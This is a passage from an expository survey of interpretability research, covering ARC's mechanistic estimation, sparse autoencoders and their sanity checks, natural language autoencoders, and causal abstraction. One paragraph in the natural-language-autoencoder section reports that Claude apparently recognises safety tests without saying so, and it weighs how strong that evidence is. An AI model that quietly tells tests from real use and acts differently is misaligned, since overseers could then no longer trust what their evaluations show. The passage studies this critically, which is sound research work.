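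Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6 approximate the largest number so far with one particular earlier number left out, minus the latest number. Such values help because when the largest number is left out, the maximum becomes the second largest. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, the maximum is still 9 without the 3 or the 7, but falls to 7 without the 9. ARC used this idea to make a network with 22 neurons that is more accurate than the trained one.

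ARC nevertheless considers the explanation incomplete, mainly because the analysis doesn't yield an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. In addition, most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, few of the trained neurons correspond to neurons in the handmade network, and nobody has dealt with the errors in the approximations. ARC has labels for several neurons here but objects that there is no derivation, whereas Tull and colleagues object to derivations without labels.

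ARC challenged readers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on this network. Martin Keane took up the challenge on the forum LessWrong and found that the pattern of active and inactive neurons is quite stable after a large number arrives. If we know the pattern, we can ignore ReLU and multiply the remaining steps into a single matrix. Keane also describes the state as following a spiral over time, with its angle indicating a position in the sequence. To meet the challenge, someone would have to predict these patterns and their frequencies from the weights, then use them to estimate the network's accuracy. ARC still described accurate estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models" in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), a few months after releasing AlgZoo.

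### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that good mechanistic estimates always exist, provided that the estimator gets some help. For any type of network $M$, according to its *matching sampling principle*, there is a mechanistic estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the weights $\theta$ and a piece of *advice* $\pi$, which describes the structure in those weights and is at most about as long as they are. With about as much computation as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, it must achieve

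$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)])^2\big] \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would have. The network's input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and the estimator has to give the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. ARC added the context because, if there were only one average to estimate, the advice could just contain the answer. With enough possible contexts, the advice is too short to list every answer, so it has to describe something more general.

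A circuit with 100 binary inputs shows why someone might believe the principle. Suppose a simple analysis puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, and the gap is too large to be chance. Several parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, which makes them correlated. The advice can include this fact, and the estimator can account for it without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the advice can include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and the estimator checks the 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it assumes an average of 0.5 for the rest and still does slightly better than sampling.

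The principle is only that the estimate can do as well as checking cases, because some facts about a network may have no explanation, and then there is little to do but check cases. ARC expects the estimate to do much better when a network has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. Instead it calculates how the whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer. It describes each distribution by its *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all 0. The method is as follows:

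1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. Calculate what the layer's weights do to the cumulants. This step is exact, because simple rules give the cumulants of a weighted sum.
3. Estimate what the non-linear function does to them, using the first few terms of a series and dropping the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, apply the last set of weights, and read off the means.

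We can follow this in a network with two inputs. One first-layer neuron computes $A = \text{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)$ and the other computes $B = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$. Before the ReLU, both totals have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After the ReLU, $A$ and $B$ each have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and their covariance is 0.18. A neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(A - B)$. The difference $A - B$ has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.32. If $A - B$ were normally distributed, the neuron's average output would be about 0.23.

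The true average is 0.18. The estimate is too high because $A - B$ is far from normal. About a third of the time, both neurons are off and $A - B$ is exactly 0. We could correct for this with higher-order cumulants. The problem is also smaller in a wide network with random weights, because each neuron adds up many weakly related terms and such sums are close to normal.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights. They proved that if their estimation method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. To reach a small squared error $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the fastest version of their method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proofs assume a fixed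 number of layers and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, but experiments with it showed the same trend.

The team had to modify the basic method to achieve this. Covariances between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so the terms dropped in step 3 soon become negligible. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink, and neither do the errors from terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The method therefore treats those terms separately. When the team removed this separate treatment and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

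The team compared its estimates for networks 256 neurons wide with averages over 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the team hasn't optimised the code.

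The advantage is greatest for rare events. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, giving the method about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the method was off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) describes cumulant propagation as one case of a general method that alternates between computing one step of a calculation and simplifying the result before it becomes unmanageable. The method performs roughly as well as sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

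### A contest in estimation

In mid-2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited people to do better on random networks. Contestants submitted programs that used a network's weights to estimate each output neuron's average value within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling, which the rules allowed.

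The first main phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. One participant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), attributes this to depth, because each layer adds a small error to the estimated means and later layers pass it on without reducing it. The advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. The survey can't explain the highest scores, because the teams behind them published nothing.

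For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averaged an estimate calculated from the weights with one from sampling, in a ratio of three to one. In the first phase, some teams used a quick analysis of the weights to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and used their samples on the rest. Structure in the weights can thus help with estimation even when it can't replace sampling.

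### Can "mechanistic" be made precise?

An explanation is formal only if its rules are stated, but the most important rule here, that the estimator must be mechanistic, is informal. ARC spent about six months on a possible remedy. The squared error of sampling after $N$ runs is proportional to $1/N$, so the sum of these errors over all $N$ grows without limit, like $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots$. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its sum is finite. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this purely mathematical property and hoped that they were mechanistic.

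In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked in the proof language Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries to a random function, and it means the main version is very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling.

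The property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have it too, and they are not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues now think it less likely that a simple formal substitute exists. Particular methods can still be well defined. Cumulant propagation, for example, is a fixed procedure that anyone can run and check, but there is no general rule for deciding which procedures count as explanations.

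### Learned structure and the burden on advice

The results on random networks show little about explaining what a network has learned, because those networks have not been trained. ARC says that they need no advice, since they contain no structure to point out. It compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights, so a method that keeps its estimate accurate through each step of training has to begin with a random network.

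Nobody has yet completed the inductive step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the method drops them. Advice would have to indicate which to keep. For a network with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, ARC found that the advice can hold the tables of numbers the estimator needs. In late 2025, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to combine these tables.

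The principle therefore depends heavily on the advice. If finding the advice is as hard as understanding the network, the principle only restates the problem. ARC responds with a stronger version, in which a second program monitors training and writes the advice as structure appears, taking no more time than training itself, up to a constant factor. If this works, producing the advice would at most roughly double the compute needed for a model.

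ARC has another reason to track a network's weights during training. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would reveal the network's structure. An estimate "computed from the weights" may therefore also need a record of how the weights changed during training.

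The estimator also can't always check the advice. Suppose the training program tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high average output. A program that observed the training can report this, but there may be no short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the report without checking it. In a compact proof, by contrast, a false interpretation can only loosen the bound. ARC accepts unverifiable advice because its guarantee covers the average over training runs. That is reasonable for forecasting, but a single estimate can be wrong with nothing in its derivation to show the error.

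*A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that, as of June 2026, ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. It says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

### Does a number answer the question "why"?

The reasoning that leads to an estimate of a model's accuracy could explain that accuracy. The number alone, such as 95.3%, doesn't show why the model is that accurate, and ARC doesn't offer it as the explanation, because sampling would provide it too. In the network with ten weights, the reasoning shows that the network makes mistakes because two coefficients that should be equal differ by one part in 2,048. An engineer could use this to correct the network, much as ARC did in making its perfect version.

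In a larger network, the reasoning might consist of millions of cumulants. Like a trace, it would be hard to learn from, but it would cover the whole range of inputs instead of one. It would not be a rewrite explanation, because the neurons have no labels. It might also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement of a causal chain without gaps, because the estimator assumes independence where no connection has been found.

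An estimate computed from the weights does better on explanatory faithfulness, because it can be faithful to a network's intermediate steps, at least on average, while the parts remain uninterpreted. Cumulant propagation predicts the mean and variance of every neuron in every layer, and we can compare these with the real values without deciding what any neuron stands for. AIcrowd similarly reports errors for all layers, which shows where an estimate starts to go wrong.

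An estimate of the model's average behaviour over many inputs is not useful to the rejected loan applicant, because for a single input it has no advantage over running the model once.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's programme depends on the idea that striking behaviour always has a reason, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. In 2025 it published a precise version about *reversible circuits*, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length and never give two different inputs the same output.

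A circuit on strings of $3n$ bits has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. A circuit would be extremely unlikely to have this property by chance. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a chance of about one in 1,000 of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of getting none would be about one in $10^{445}$.

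According to the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, there is a fast checking program $V$ that reads a circuit $C$ and a piece of advice $\pi$, such that:

- for every circuit with property $P$, some reasonably short $\pi$ makes $V$ accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow at most polynomially with the size of the circuit.

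The conjecture requires $V$ to reject only 99% of random circuits, so $V$ can accept some circuits that lack the property. If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, acceptance would prove that a circuit has it. Every circuit with the property would then have a short proof of it, and every logical formula with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false. Under the conjecture, the advice has to show that a circuit is special in a way that makes the coincidence unsurprising, but it doesn't have to prove that the coincidence holds.

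If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has an explanation of this type, including circuits too complicated for anyone to interpret. The conjecture does not imply the same for neural networks, though Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose wide random networks as an alternative starting point for the conjecture. It also does not imply that anyone could find the advice in a reasonable time or learn anything from reading it.

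## Can meanings be found for the parts after training?

The internal parts of a transformer have no meaning by default, so a rewrite explanation of its output is possible only if someone finds meanings for them after training. Researchers can test for a concept they already have in mind, break a model's activations (its intermediate values) into features and label those, or train a language model to describe activations in sentences.

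### Reading a concept off the activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept applies to the input. To build one for positive sentiment, we collect film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative, run the model on each, and record the residual stream $x$ at some layer. We then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

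is close to 1 for positive reviews and close to 0 for negative ones. The model itself doesn't change. To check the probe, we measure its accuracy on reviews that we didn't use to fit it.

A successful probe gives an abstract interpretation of one direction in the residual stream, because $w \cdot x$ tracks sentiment, and a rough concrete one, because high values mean "positive" and low values mean "negative". But it meets only the first of Harding's three criteria for representation, because it shows that the activations carry the information but not that the model uses it. If a loan application mentions Lyon, a probe may detect a French city in the activations even if no later layer uses that fact.

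Probes also depend on researchers to supply the concept, so they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

### Two features in one neuron

We could instead look at what each neuron responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write as

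$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries, each $f_j$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$, which works because nearly all the $a_j$ are zero at any one time.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features: dogs as (1, 0), contracts as (1, 1) and rain as (0, 1). The first neuron is active for both dogs and contracts, so we can't tell from its value which of them a text is about. The second neuron distinguishes them, since it is 0 for dogs and 1 for contracts. Together, the two values identify the feature as long as only one is present. But a text about a dog in the rain gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same activation as for contracts.

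### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to recover the features from the activations. It first turns $x$ into a longer vector $z$, then uses $z$ to reconstruct $x$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

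$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises active latents. Some versions replace the second term with a limit on how many latents can be active.

In the example with two neurons, this autoencoder has one latent for each feature:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad z_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

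Dogs give $z = (1, 0, 0)$, contracts give $(0, 1, 0)$ and rain gives $(0, 0, 1)$. If the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the three feature directions, all the reconstructions are exact. But the dog in the rain also gives $(0, 1, 0)$, the latent for contracts. The right answer, $(1, 0, 1)$, would reconstruct the activation equally well but have a penalty of $2\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so training favours the wrong one.

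Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These autoencoders turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, of which 80 to 320 are typically active. The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is 1 if $\hat{x}$ always equals $x$, and 0 if $\hat{x}$ is no closer to $x$ than the average activation is. One of the autoencoders reached 0.85 with 160 active latents.

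A second check puts $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$ and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Researchers usually compare this with the effect of replacing $x$ with zeros. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3, rises to 3.3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 11 with zeros. The reconstruction then avoids 96% of the increase caused by zeros. This percentage makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing $x$ with zeros raises the loss so much. A more meaningful comparison is with a model trained on less compute. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 running on an autoencoder's reconstructions performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

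A *transcoder* is similar to an autoencoder, but it imitates a component instead of reconstructing a value. It takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to produce that layer's output using only a few active latents. In a diagram, an autoencoder analyses the value on a wire, while a transcoder replaces a box with one whose parts may be easier to label.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that an explanation found with a transcoder is first of all an explanation of the transcoder, which is a substitute for the original layer. A transcoder is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the original layer's, even if its latents correspond to nothing in that layer. Researchers can partly test for such a correspondence by changing one of the transcoder's latents and measuring the effect on the original model's output.

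### Labels written by language models

Nothing in the training of an autoencoder requires its latents to be readable. The labels come afterwards, usually from a language model, since there are too many latents for people to examine. Korznikov and colleagues' procedure is typical:

1. Collect up to 15 passages of text that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Have a language model write a short description of what they have in common, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".
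3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 100 passages, half of which activate the latent.
4. Have it predict which ones do, and use its accuracy as the label's score.

For one type of autoencoder, the average score over 200 latents was 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, got 0.839 for a different autoencoder on the same language model. This score barely changed with other random seeds, but a repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other measures on artificial data with known features, but couldn't check this one because artificial features have no names in ordinary language.

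Even a score of 0.90 is less impressive outside the test, where most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active in 10 of 1,000 passages, and we use its label to predict which ones, with 90% accuracy on both active and inactive passages. We would predict activity in 9 of the 10 active passages but also in 99 of the 990 inactive ones, so only about one in twelve of those predictions would be right.

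These labels are abstract interpretations with a small concrete part. Zero means the concept is absent and a positive value means it is present, but the test doesn't show how the meaning of 8 differs from that of 4. An earlier method from OpenAI tested this by having a language model predict the activation values and comparing its predictions with the real ones. That method takes a lot of compute, so most researchers now use yes-or-no tests.

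A label can also predict activations well by describing something that often occurs alongside what the latent responds to. The prediction may then fail on different data. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore adds two tests: whether the label picks out this latent rather than unrelated ones, and whether changing the latent affects the behaviour that the label describes.

We can also start from a concept and look for its latent. Chanin reports that probes using only an autoencoder's latents averaged 76% accuracy across 113 datasets with one latent, and 80% with five. Many of the concepts people test for therefore don't match any one latent closely.

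### Do networks have reason to use human concepts?

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) consider it a misconception that networks learn human concepts by accident when trained to classify images or complete sentences. Tull and colleagues call it a myth, and the two papers give several reasons to doubt it.

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off neurons at random so that a network can't rely too heavily on any of them. This encourages the network to spread information over many neurons, which is a good reason not to expect one concept per neuron. But a sparse autoencoder looks for directions that can involve every neuron in a layer, so dropout isn't a reason to expect that method to fail.

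Freiesleben and König also argue that a unit can be active whenever a concept is present without playing that concept's causal role. A neuron in a bird classifier may respond to wings, yet removing it may hardly change how the network classifies birds with different wings. The same objection applies to autoencoder latents and probes. Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations can't show whether a feature plays the causal role its label suggests, so researchers have to intervene on each feature.

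Their third reason is that people share concepts partly because they need to communicate, whereas networks have no such need and can often solve a simple task by a shortcut. This is more convincing for image classifiers than for language models, because a language model has to track many of the distinctions people make in words to predict what they will write next. That gives us reason to expect familiar concepts near the input and output, but the steps in between could still be quite foreign to us.

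By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the *principle of explanatory optimism* and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. If they are right, researchers in the field have to hope the principle is true, but their need for it is not evidence that it is.

The principle is weaker than the belief that Freiesleben and König criticize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to us, and Ayonrinde has proposed teaching such concepts to people. A network could therefore satisfy the principle without using any concept we already have. The disagreement is about whether we could learn the unfamiliar ones, which Freiesleben and König think is questionable. Tull and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether a concept people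 had to learn from a network would count as "human-friendly".

### Random networks and random features

If label scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia family of language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights). They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders at several layers of each version and had a language model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. That language model then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the latent.

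The labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones in many settings, especially in the larger models. In a further control, the team gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Labels for this version scored close to chance, so not just any label can pass the test.

In random networks, each latent tended to respond to one particular token. For example, one was active on the word "small", whether the text was about small dogs or a small version of a product. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well.

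Heap and colleagues suggest a reason why random networks have features. Suppose the input is already a sparse combination of features, $x = Da$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and most entries of $a$ are zero. Multiplying $x$ by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)a$. The directions change, but the same few entries of $a$ are active, so an autoencoder can still look for them. The team's experiments with toy data suggest that random non-linear layers may even make activations sparser.

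So "small" is a correct label for that latent, and the random network does carry the word forward. But the network has no abilities that need explaining. A latent can score highly because we can describe what activates it, even if it has nothing to do with what the model learned.

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Their most successful baseline started with random directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or higher throughout training. The table gives their main comparison.

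| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Restricted baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing single facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure is the most surprising, because it involves intervening on the model. Researchers replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Such edits can evidently succeed with directions that stayed close to random ones.

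However, a direction that stays "close to random" can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times its own length. Freezing the directions completely lowered explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7. Training therefore improves an autoencoder, but its scores are high partly for reasons unrelated to finding the model's own features.

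The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders could therefore reconstruct activations without identifying most of the features that produced them.

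Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but we can check whether different autoencoders find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a list of the features the model uses. Their advice is compatible with Tull and colleagues' definition of an interpretation, which doesn't require uniqueness, but it is harder to reconcile with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that a network which generalises well contains a single ideal explanation of itself.

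### Describing an activation in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that does not use a dictionary of features. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short English text, and the other turns that text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small.

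If the descriptions were accurate, they would be the closest thing yet to a concrete interpretation of the residual stream, because they would give every value of the vector its own meaning. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60 to 80% of the variance at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The descriptions of activations have been useful for finding hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The team could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description and using the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and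 edited versions. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written poem changed the rhyme about half the time.

Many of the individual statements are false, though. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), statements about the theme of the input were right 64% of the time for Opus 4.6, but those about details only 24%. The same post reports a revealing control on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both copies normally practise on summaries written by Claude. The researchers had Claude write false descriptions instead. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary one, although only 0.7% of its statements about the text were plausible. (The ordinary one managed just 7.6%.)

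One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, and this token is very informative about the activation. Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that a text can identify an activation without describing what it does, and that the training tests only whether the text identifies the activation.

They apply this to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that Claude sometimes recognises a safety test without mentioning it. Descriptions saying that Claude recognises a test become less common when researchers make the test more realistic, as we would expect if the descriptions are right. But the same would happen if the activation represented only that the prompt looks artificial. The experiment supports the claim that something in the model tracks the difference, but doesn't establish that "the model believes this is a test" is the right label for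 it.

### What the unlabelled remainder does to a proof

As of late 2026, these methods give language models a partial and mostly abstract interpretation. They label many directions in the activations at chosen layers, but the labels are unreliable in detail. Labeling a value also doesn't explain what the attention heads and MLPs do with that value. Transcoders help with MLPs, but they do so by replacing them.

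Errors in the labels weaken a formal argument, and so does whatever the features leave out. If a derivation uses ten labels, and each independently has a 90% chance of fitting the input, all ten fit only about 35% of the time. Someone can still write down the derivation, but at least one of its equations is false for most inputs.

An activation $x$ can be written as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the labelled reconstruction and $e$ is the error, the part that the features leave out. If the explained variance is 0.85, the squared length of $e$ averages 15% of the variance, so a typical error is $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$ times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average one. If the next layer can stretch distances by a factor of three, the error after it could be larger than that typical distance. These figures describe an average error, but a guarantee about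 every input needs a limit on the largest one.

We could avoid the approximation by keeping $e$ in the derivation as an extra, unlabelled term. A neuron in the next layer might then compute $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e)$. If the labelled features contribute 0.2 and the error contributes −0.3, the neuron is off, although the features alone would have turned it on. An exact explanation of this has to cite the −0.3, which has no meaning. By Tull and colleagues' standard, it isn't a rewrite explanation, however good the labels on the features are.

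## Can interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

A label that predicts when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does, so researchers also test labels by changing a network's internal values. *Causal abstraction* makes this kind of test precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm with labelled steps and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always have the same effect on the output.

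### Swapping one value

The usual example is *hierarchical equality*, a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is four items, and the output is

$$((a = b) = (c = d)),$$

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm works out whether $a = b$, works out whether $c = d$, and compares the two results.

Let the base input be (2, 2, 5, 7) and the source input be (1, 3, 4, 4). Only the first pair matches in the base and only the second pair matches in the source, so the algorithm outputs false for both. Now we run the algorithm on the base but replace the value of $a = b$ with its value from the source, which is false. Since $c = d$ is also false in the base, the two values agree and the output becomes true. This kind of swap is called an *interchange intervention*. Neither input gives true by itself, so a network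 can't produce the predicted answer by repeating its output for either one.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small handmade network for this task. In a version adapted from theirs, the first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad \text{ReLU}(c-d), \quad \text{ReLU}(d-c).$$

The first two add up to $p$, the distance between $a$ and $b$, and the other two add up to $q$, the distance between $c$ and $d$. The rest of the network calculates $|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)$ and outputs "true" if the result is zero or less. The output is correct for all whole numbers from 0 to 199.

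We match the variable $a = b$ to the first two neurons, which have equal values exactly when $a$ equals $b$.

| Run | First-layer neurons | $p$ | $q$ | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 | false |
| Source | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | false |
| Base, with the first two neurons from the source | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 | −3.96 | true |

The network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. If we had matched $a = b$ to the first and third neurons instead, the swap would have replaced two zeros with two zeros. The answer would have stayed false, so we would have known the match was wrong.

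Tull and colleagues' definition of an interpretation doesn't include such a test. A successful match also gives the two neurons a concrete interpretation, because equal values mean "the first pair matches" and unequal values mean "the first pair doesn't match". If a match held for every base and source, it could supply the labelled equations that a rewrite explanation needs.

### Alignment maps

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $s + t$ and another holds $s - t$, where $s$ and $t$ are variables of the algorithm. If $s = 3$ and $t = 1$, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Replacing the value of just one neuron would change both $s$ and $t$. To change only $s$, we can translate (4, 2) into $(s, t) = (3, 1)$, replace the 3 with, say, 5, and translate (5, 1) back into (6, 4).

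An *alignment map* $\phi$ does this translation. It is a reversible function from a layer's activations to the same number of new coordinates. Researchers assign some of these to each variable of the algorithm and leave the rest unused. To swap a variable $V$, they calculate

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_V,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

which takes the coordinates for $V$ from the source and all the others from the base. They then run the remaining layers on $h_{\text{new}}$. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. In a true-or-false task, guessing gives about 50%.

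Geiger and other colleagues developed *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map $\phi$ to make the swaps succeed. In the original method, $\phi$ is an orthogonal matrix, so it can only rotate or reflect the activations. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, the researchers failed to match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons, but they found the variables by rotating a hidden layer.

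### Why some map always works

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires $\phi$ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task has a perfect alignment with every algorithm for that task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
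- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to provide a coordinate for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. The team proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

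The proof is easiest to follow for one layer with two coordinates, one for $a = b$ and one spare:

1. Number all the inputs, and let $\phi$ turn the activations for input $k$ into the pair $(k, k)$. Either coordinate now identifies the whole input, so we can look up whether $a = b$ from the first coordinate alone.
2. Let the base be input 8 and the source input 3. The swap produces the pair (3, 8). No input gives this pair, so we are still free to choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ turns it into.
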